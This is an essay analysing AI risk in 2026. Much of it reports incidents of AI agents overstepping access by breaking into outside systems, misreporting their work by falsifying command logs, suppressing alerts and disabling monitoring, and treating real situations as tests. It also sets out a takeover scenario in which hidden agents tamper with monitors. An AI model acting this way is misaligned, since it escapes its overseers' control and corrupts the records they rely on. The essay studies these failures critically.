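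The company did catch other problems early. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how it threw away three days of training in February because a model had started to game its reward, and later suspended more than a tenth of its training exercises until it had fixed faults in them. We should expect to hear less about such successes than about failures, because a fault that never leaves the laboratory isn't news. But Anthropic admits that its big security effort in the spring overlooked tests, especially those run by other firms, and that staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training exercises that really were flawed.

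More cases came out during the autumn. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure scheme. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covered cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these incidents critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. *‘Significant loss of control’* (Hindustan Times) describes a fourth incident at Anthropic, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

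It is hard to tell from incident counts whether the problem is getting worse. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. People were running more agents by then and looking harder for incidents after July, so the count could have risen even if each agent had become safer. Nobody has a rate for AI agents comparable to airline deaths per flight.

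### Models that recognise a test

Builders rely on tests to find faults before release, which works only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. But models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a thousand records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each kind, the best model would have rated the test as the likelier one 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. That model is now well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at recognizing tests.

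Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 10 percent of real situations. If it recognises 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 2 percent of tests. Its builders would then underestimate the danger by a factor of five, and running more of the same tests wouldn't correct the error. The model needn't be plotting anything, since Ofria's evolving programs passed his tests without having any intentions.

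A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Claude Mythos 5 did this in one of Anthropic's break-ins. It first reasoned that publishing a piece of malicious software would be a real attack if done on the real internet, and wrote that this was "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. The year really was 2026, and fifteen real systems ran the software. A model that learns to behave well only when it thinks the situation is real would still be dangerous whenever it mistook a real situation for a test.

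Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company at some point in all four of its runs, but continued the attack each time. The newest of the three models also identified its target as real and stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Investigators also rely on records of what an agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had worked hard to falsify theirs. In about 7 percent of the records they studied, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command while it ran another. These were small, obvious trials, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. But a person would read the same records afterwards. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging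 Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

For now, agents' written reasoning is another source of evidence. The agents in the Hugging Face attack made little effort to disguise theirs, even when they were planning to falsify everything else, which is why OpenAI's monitor works so well on them. Builders should try hard to keep this reasoning readable, because otherwise they would often have to guess why a model did what it did.

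### Who finds the cause, and who makes the repair?

After an air crash, investigators who don't work for the manufacturer can seize the wreckage and publish what they find. METR and Redwood had no such powers. OpenAI invited them in, limited their questions mostly to one week in July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The agreement didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, or whether the planned repairs would be enough. METR and Redwood took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also call their access an excellent precedent, and it was, because outsiders had seen so little before.

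METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse the training data. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the discussion site LessWrong went further. He wanted OpenAI to give a neutral party the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. He thought the law should require this after serious incidents if OpenAI would not do it voluntarily. This seems right if we want AI to follow aviation's example, because when a company decides which questions investigators may ask, outsiders can't be sure it has learned from its failures, even if it has.

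Governments have started to apply some pressure. Fifteen states have demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued the company on 16 November. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it was taking misalignment seriously and that every major AI lab had identified the same problem.

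The number comes from OpenAI's own reports to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. The state is asking each defendant for $2,500 per violation, so the two OpenAI organisations it names would owe about $400,000 in total if a court counted every incident once against each. Bonta also wants an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, and that would matter far more than the money.

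The repairs themselves are promising but mostly untested. OpenAI found that the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT made them over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. It now requires staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has built a system that blocks attempts to escape from a sandbox, and it asks outside testers to check beforehand that their tasks can be solved at all. (No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and the agents' discussions were almost entirely about those.)

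Repairing a trained model is harder than replacing a part, because a change can have unexpected effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times quotes the company's guess that this came from training models to resist *prompt injections*, which are instructions an attacker hides in text that a model will read. If the guess is right, training meant to make the model safer caused a new kind of misbehaviour, much as a gas that made refrigerators safer damaged the ozone layer. But this time OpenAI found the problem within weeks and before it did any harm, as we would expect if the third premise is true.

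People may also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. After outages at Microsoft, several large companies and America's aviation regulator in November, the Homeland Security secretary said that a contact of his suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigators instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. If officials can't quickly tell an AI attack from an ordinary technical failure, they may also mistake a real attack for a routine fault.

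### Could we survive the first serious failure?

Ng sees "engineering problems to be solved" in the Hugging Face attack, and he credits OpenAI with taking the security of its agents much more seriously since. There is good support for his view. The attack, a break-in at a company that hosts AI models, did fairly little harm for a first large failure of this kind, and as far as anyone knows, nobody died. The victim noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, the company published an unusually detailed account, and outsiders learned things about groups of agents that they had not learned from any laboratory exercise. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot".

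But the builders' argument assumes that faults are harmless during testing, and here the tests themselves caused the damage. Pinker asked who would hand control to a machine without testing it, and LeCun said that nobody would put a thousand people on an untried jet. OpenAI's model was still in the laboratory when it reached a real company, and withholding a dangerous model from the public does not protect against that. Builders have begun to respond with stronger sandboxes. They will still need to know that a sandbox is strong enough before they put a more capable model inside it, and OpenAI had tested and approved the sandbox it used here.

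Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks we may not get another warning this clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she says she had expected a few agents trying to steal answers, but found hundreds working together, risking their own tasks for the group and researching how to cover their tracks. She writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier.

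Her next fear is a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without permission and hides from its staff. The group could tamper with the monitoring and influence the company's later models, and it would gain more power as people handed over more of the work. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. The agents in July weren't trying to hide from people, but she thinks they easily could have.

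Cotra's "50%" is an impression, and nobody knows how long the road to a takeover is. The agents in July also got in each other's way, argued, and spent days on a misunderstanding about how OpenAI would score them. Starting a hidden operation is much easier than keeping one going for years while staff, auditors and other AI systems look for it. Her point about evidence is more convincing. A more careful group of agents would leave fewer traces, so we might be least likely to see the failures we most need to learn from.

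Others expect failures that are easy to see but much bigger. Amodei warned in September that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Russell pointed out that such events have so far happened in computer networks but could easily happen in financial markets. The world could recover from even hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as it has from wars and financial crises. Such damage would be a disaster but not an AI catastrophe, and the third premise could still hold, provided that people were able to remove the agents afterwards.

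The dispute is about whether people can recover from the first failure of a system strong enough to resist them. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can't, because such a system would stop them from trying again. Ng expects builders to encounter many smaller failures first and to solve the problem before they build a system that strong. Either view could prove right, depending on how quickly AI improves compared with how quickly people learn.

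### What gradual progress would have to look like

Ng's reading holds only if dangerous behaviour first appears in systems too weak to do lasting harm, as it did in July. People also have to notice it, which becomes less likely as models get better at recognising tests and altering records. Ng's reading would fail for a system that behaved well while it was weak because misbehaving wouldn't yet work, however slowly its abilities grew.

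Builders then have to find the cause and repair it before they build something much stronger. If the damage that AI agents could do doubles every six months, and a working repair comes two months after a failure, the next failure of the same kind can be at most about a quarter worse. If the repair takes 18 months, the next failure can be eight times as bad. Airlines could take longer over repairs because a new airliner held perhaps twice as many people as the last one and often came a decade later. OpenAI needed ten weeks just to find out what its agents were doing. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, ten weeks is between a fifth and two-fifths of the time available.

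The repair also has to work on the next model. A new aircraft part does the same job in every plane of that type, but each new AI model is trained separately and may get around a safeguard that stopped the last one. The best evidence for the optimistic reading would therefore be builders themselves catching each fault sooner than the one before, over a series of new models, with outside investigators confirming it. Anthropic's model that stopped and the emails that OpenAI's agent never copied are early signs of this, while the incidents that OpenAI rated critical and took months to discover or disclose are signs of the opposite.

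Finally, trial and error protects people only if they understand the last error before they begin the next trial. Engineers eventually found out what was wrong with the Comet, and the 21 people who died near Naples would have lived if the airline had kept its planes grounded until then.

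## Would builders hold back an unsafe system when rivals press on?

Builders would sometimes hold back an unsafe system, at least for a few weeks. In 2026 OpenAI interrupted training twice and shelved a new model, and Anthropic delayed its next one. But each company decided for itself when it was safe to carry on, and in February Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause.

The first premise of the builders' argument is that builders want good outcomes, and the fourth is that they would withhold an unsafe system. Most of the public distrusts the leaders of AI companies, but even Coxon didn't accuse his colleagues of wishing harm. LeCun has a different worry, and TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest danger. A company could gain that kind of control while meaning well. The first premise is probably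 true of most builders, in that a catastrophe would horrify them. The fourth doesn't follow from it, because people who want a good outcome can still have reasons to release an unsafe system.

### A race that nobody wants to lose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

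Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. It also loses ε/*n*, because it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway and would now win with a slightly more dangerous AI. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), so every team chooses that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with µ, which measures how much skill matters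 relative to cutting safety.

The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. Suppose *e* = 1 and two teams both know that one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the other team could win by dropping to just under 0.2. It would prefer building an AI with nearly a 20 percent chance of working to losing. The leader foresees this and cuts its own safety to 0.3. The other team could then catch up only by giving up every precaution, which would gain it nothing. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

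Information sometimes helps, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be completely safe and still win. But the added danger in close races outweighs this benefit. Teams with no information can't tell whether skimping on safety would win them the race. With two teams and µ = 2, it probably wouldn't, so they don't skimp at all.

Real builders know a lot about one another, because they publish test scores and sell their systems to anyone who wants to compare them. The model's figures aren't forecasts, though, because it assumes that one winner takes everything and that precautions only slow a team down. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, points out that a system has to be safe in some respects to work in the real world. That gives companies a commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice, but less reason to look for rare ones. The model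 does show that good intentions aren't enough. The teams in the table's first row would all much rather see a rival succeed than a disaster happen, but they still face a 23 percent risk of disaster when each team knows how far along the others are.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, merge, or agree to take more precautions than they otherwise would. Such an agreement works only if the teams can check one another's precautions. In their model, the information that raises the danger is about capability, so a company that let outsiders inspect its safety work wouldn't necessarily make the race worse.

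### Ten careful builders, one mistake

Builders could release an unsafe system even if none of them cared about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if they all care only about the common good, the person who takes the step will be whoever thinks most highly of it, and that person usually overrates it. In the 1850s many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, did so in 1859, and rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

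Suppose ten well-meaning builders each have an unsafe system, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one releases an unsafe system.

In practice their mistakes wouldn't be independent, since builders read the same research and use similar tests. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would be only 5 percent, but all ten would release their systems together. If half of each builder's 5 percent came from a flaw in a test that all ten use, and the other half arose independently, the chance that at least one releases an unsafe system would be about 25 percent.

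Consultation helps a lot when builders' mistakes are independent. If a release needed the agreement of just one other builder, the 40 percent risk would fall to about 9 percent. If it needed a majority of the ten, the risk would fall to about three in a million. A majority vote helps much less with the flawed test. About 2.5 percent of the risk would remain, because when that test is wrong, it misleads everyone who votes.

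Builders may also struggle to coordinate. People often still disagree after sharing everything they know, and competitors who agree on when to release products may break antitrust law. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei thinks governments may need to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

A builder who can't consult anyone can still correct for the curse by asking, before she goes ahead, what she would believe if she learned that the nine others had looked at similar evidence and decided against it. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, people's estimates of a project's value are typically off by about 1. If only one person can act, she should go ahead if her estimate is above 0. That threshold rises to 0.54 if one other person could also act, and to 1 if three others could. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*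 argues that the problem mostly affects people who don't make this correction. That seems right in theory, but a company has to know roughly how many others face the same decision and how often they are wrong, and it has to raise its threshold even though the others might not.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that history doesn't show unilateral action to be harmful overall, and adds that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection is a good reason not to demand everybody's permission for ordinary inventions. It is weaker for AI catastrophe, because humanity survived every mistake in the historical record.

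The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone to take part, because one refusal can stop it. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an earlier pledge, which Anthropic made in June, to slow down only if every rival did the same. It calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. If each of ten companies independently had a 95 percent chance of agreeing to a slowdown, the chance that all ten agreed would be only about 60 percent.

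### When other people would pay for the damage

A company might judge the danger correctly and still go ahead, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would gain $100 billion from releasing a system that has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 billion, five times the company's gain. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion.

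On those figures, the company would profit from any release with less than a 10 percent chance of disaster. Society should object once the chance is above 0.2 percent, or 0.4 percent if customers would gain another $100 billion. Between 0.4 and 10 percent, a company that thinks only of its shareholders would release a system that everyone else should want held back.

Making companies pay for the damage they cause narrows this gap but can't close it. No court could collect $50 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules but says they aren't enough alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the incentives "do not line up".

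The arithmetic also leaves out executives' fear for their own lives. But an executive who expects a rival to take the same risk anyway won't feel much safer for holding back, and he will be poorer. Quartz reports that in a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

### What companies held back in 2026

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a builder doing what the fourth premise predicts. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's rivals were selling their own products at the time.

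OpenAI had also paused training twice. In August it paused, for two weeks, the reward-based training that prepares its latest models for release, and its post *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that during this pause it set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and that they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

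That was a good use of 11 days, but only OpenAI judged whether it was enough. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that takes some effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

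Anthropic held back the general release of its Mythos model from February to June. In a later post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei said this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Even so, Fortune (2026) reported in June that some big technology companies and banks were using the model and that Anthropic was adding 150 more organisations. Limiting access like this makes misuse harder but does less to prevent loss of control, because the model is already running in many places.

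Then in September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow down, because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. (The essay links its slogan to "Pacing the Frontier", a letter by people who work in AI.) He proposed that every company give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments then try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

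According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic also announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't ready. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 would follow. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

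### How much did the restraint cost?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. But Anthropic's customers would hardly have noticed the delay. Tech Trenches notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent early on the day of the announcement. Index funds that had to buy the stock that day probably caused some of the rise, but investors clearly didn't see the delay as a disaster.

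Outsiders also can't check the delay, since they never saw the original schedule. The best evidence for it is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could have got Anthropic into legal trouble. The prospectus also shows that the news of 30 November was at least five weeks old.

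The 14-day wait has drawn the harshest criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50, when the driver needs to stop. In December, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes that the decisive stretch of self-improvement will take six generations of Claude, so the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

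Amodei's own target is much longer than that. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and six of those would come to between 12 and 18 months. So the wait he proposes for everyone might just reach his target, and the one his company has adopted alone can't come close. (Both totals are generous, because researchers can go on improving models by other means while they wait.)

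The race model predicts this difference, since a company can wait a long time without falling behind only if its rivals wait too. It also predicts something like Anthropic's change of policy in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in the model behaves almost exactly this way, taking more precautions when its lead is larger. The new policy doesn't require a pause when the race is close, which is when a promise to pause is most useful.

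Not all of Anthropic's rivals had slowed down by then. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's first essay, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release what they developed. Withholding a release wouldn't prevent break-ins during testing.

### Why people who fear catastrophe keep building

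The first reason Amodei gives for building something he considers dangerous is personal. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If so, each year of delay would mean many preventable deaths, which is a serious reason to hurry. But a catastrophe would prevent the cures altogether, while a delay would only postpone them.

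Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", so a careful company can reduce them. It can also lead its rivals to be more careful, which he calls a *race to the top*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

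OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators suggests that the race to the top is real. But Mowshowitz writes that the companies, though they are doing good things, haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have secrets to protect. He also objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he thinks even the best practices are still far from good enough.

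Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. This is the most important thing he says about restraint, but Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. The complaint is fair, because a promise to stop does little good if the company doesn't notice the problem, and Anthropic took about three months to notice that its models had broken into other organisations.

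Another of his reasons is that somebody else would build it. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he writes. The physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned similarly, as Bostrom and colleagues recount. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make an explosion of unprecedented power, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, which set off Britain's own project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat meant well and might have been right, but he had to guess what his enemies were doing. AI builders have to make the same kind of guess about their rivals, and they usually own shares in their projects, which Rotblat did not.

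The argument also can't be right for everyone who uses it. If five companies each join the race because they believe they are more careful than the other four, at least four are mistaken, and all five are racing. In the table above, going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. But all the teams in that model are alike, so it doesn't cover the case Amodei has in mind, in which one team really is more careful.

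Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, doubts that Amodei should be the one to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. He also insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. In January, Amodei had called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The case for joining the race depends on Amodei being right about this, because one more careful builder can then only improve how powerful AI arrives. If its arrival is not inevitable, it is coming because the builders are making it.

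Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about alignment from the simple models of the time, whereas they can learn a lot from today's. He is probably right that they can learn more now. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, China among them. If he would, then he is building mainly because others would. Mowshowitz suspects he wouldn't, which would mean that Amodei wants to build powerful AI anyway and that fear of rivals only partly explains why he does.

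### Rules that bind every rival

A law would make it easier for a company to hold back, because it would know that its American rivals had to do the same. As of early December 2026, the federal government relied mostly on companies' promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

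At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. These steps could help people notice faults, but none obliges a company to withhold a model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable when companies hire their own auditors.

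An executive order in June gave the government early access to new models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that officials get up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14. TVW describes this screening as voluntary too.

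States have gone further. California's SB 53 requires some risk assessment, and New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. But binding laws don't guarantee candour. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one for its own use. President Trump has also signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI.

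Amodei wants Congress to pass a law that states could add to. Mynavi News reports that the law would require independent tests as well as the waiting period, and would let the authorities block a dangerous model's training, internal use or release. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects big companies with many lawyers to write the rules in their own favour.

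Officials can be useful even if they make mistakes as often as the builders do. In the example of ten builders, suppose that a regulator must also approve each release and has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging an unsafe system safe. The chance that any of the ten unsafe systems is released falls from 40 percent to about 2.5 percent. However, the regulator would sometimes block a safe system.

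An American law would still not cover China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Waits of 60 to 90 days could use up that lead within two to six generations if Chinese developers didn't wait too. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips out of China while negotiating with it over safety, which means asking Beijing to cooperate with a country that is openly trying to stay ahead of it.

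## What if people turn AI to harm that its builders did not intend?

Some people have already used AI for harm that its builders did not intend, and more will try. The fifth premise of the builders' argument is that other people who can use AI would not use it to cause a catastrophe. This is false if it means that nobody wants to, because a few people do want mass death, but it is easier to defend if it means that such people would not succeed. The best experiment so far found that AI gave beginners little help in a laboratory. However, it used models from mid-2025, and skilled attackers seem to get more out of AI than beginners do.

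### Nobody blames the hammer

Andrew Ng argued in New Delhi in October 2026 that users should be blamed for harm done with AI. If a person dents a wall with a hammer, he said, no one blames the hammer, so we should "hold the humans that are driving the AI responsible", NDTV Profit reports. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, had used the same comparison in September. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

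The comparison relies on what philosophers call the *neutrality thesis*, which holds that a tool is neither good nor bad and only its uses are. The same knife can peel an orange or kill someone. Heyndels, who has written about the thesis at length, says philosophers rarely defend it explicitly. Joseph Pitt did in a 2014 article with "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" in its title. Pitt accepts that people build things with purposes in mind, but he thinks values are what move people to act, and that nobody can find them in the object itself, such as in a gun's barrel or trigger.

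Critics reply that a tool's design makes some uses easy and others hard. The historian Melvin Kranzberg summarized their view in 1986 when he wrote that technology is "neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". In an essay for IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, John Danaher describes the critics' view that guns make people much more likely to be killed in a particular way. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that a design can settle a political question. His best-known example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which he said the planner Robert Moses had wanted low so that buses, and the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on them, couldn't reach the beach. Historians dispute this account of Moses's motives, but a low bridge blocks buses regardless of why it was built low.

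Pitt is probably right that a gun has no values, but the critics' argument doesn't depend on guns having values. To predict harm, we need to know what a tool lets people do that they couldn't do before.

The neutrality thesis also undercuts the builders' argument. If only the user's purposes matter, a maker's good intentions can't protect anyone from a user with bad ones. Andreessen's description of AI as something that people own, use and control is a reason not to fear a machine that rebels, but the outcome still depends on whoever controls it. If the critics are right, builders do affect the outcome, but only by making some uses easier or harder. A chemist who publishes a recipe for poison, for example, helps poisoners even if he means well.

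### Tools and agents

Unlike a hammer, an AI agent chooses many of its own steps. People argued about this difference long before companies sold agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for concentrating on AI systems that act to achieve a goal. He thought people could instead build a *tool AI*, which would work out an answer, show it to the user and stop there. His example was Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

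Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* that building AI as a tool that only advises people works for simple software but may not work for a system that searches for solutions to hard problems. The user says what a solution must achieve, and a powerful search may return a plan that achieves it in a harmful way the user doesn't notice. The search might also involve so much planning that the system starts to behave like an agent. In 2016 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, added the economic argument that an agent is worth more than an adviser because it doesn't have to wait for a person at every step. For example, a trading program whose owner approves every trade will usually lose to one that trades by itself. Branwen also argued that an agent can learn faster if it chooses what to try next.

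Gwern's argument has held up well, since companies now sell agents, and competition gives each company a reason to remove the remaining steps where an agent waits for approval. Karnofsky was still right that a system that only gives advice is easier to control. But such a system offers no protection against misuse, because criminals can use its advice as easily as anyone else.

An agent can choose its own steps without having a will of its own. In *a bad tool always blames the workman*, Davies (2026) compares agents to macros, the recorded commands that automate repetitive jobs in Word or Excel. He imagines a macro that emails a friend to ask for help with writing macros. If it also ran whatever the friend sent back, it would still not be alive, but it would no longer be much like a simple tool such as a hammer, because its owner would have started it without knowing what it would do.

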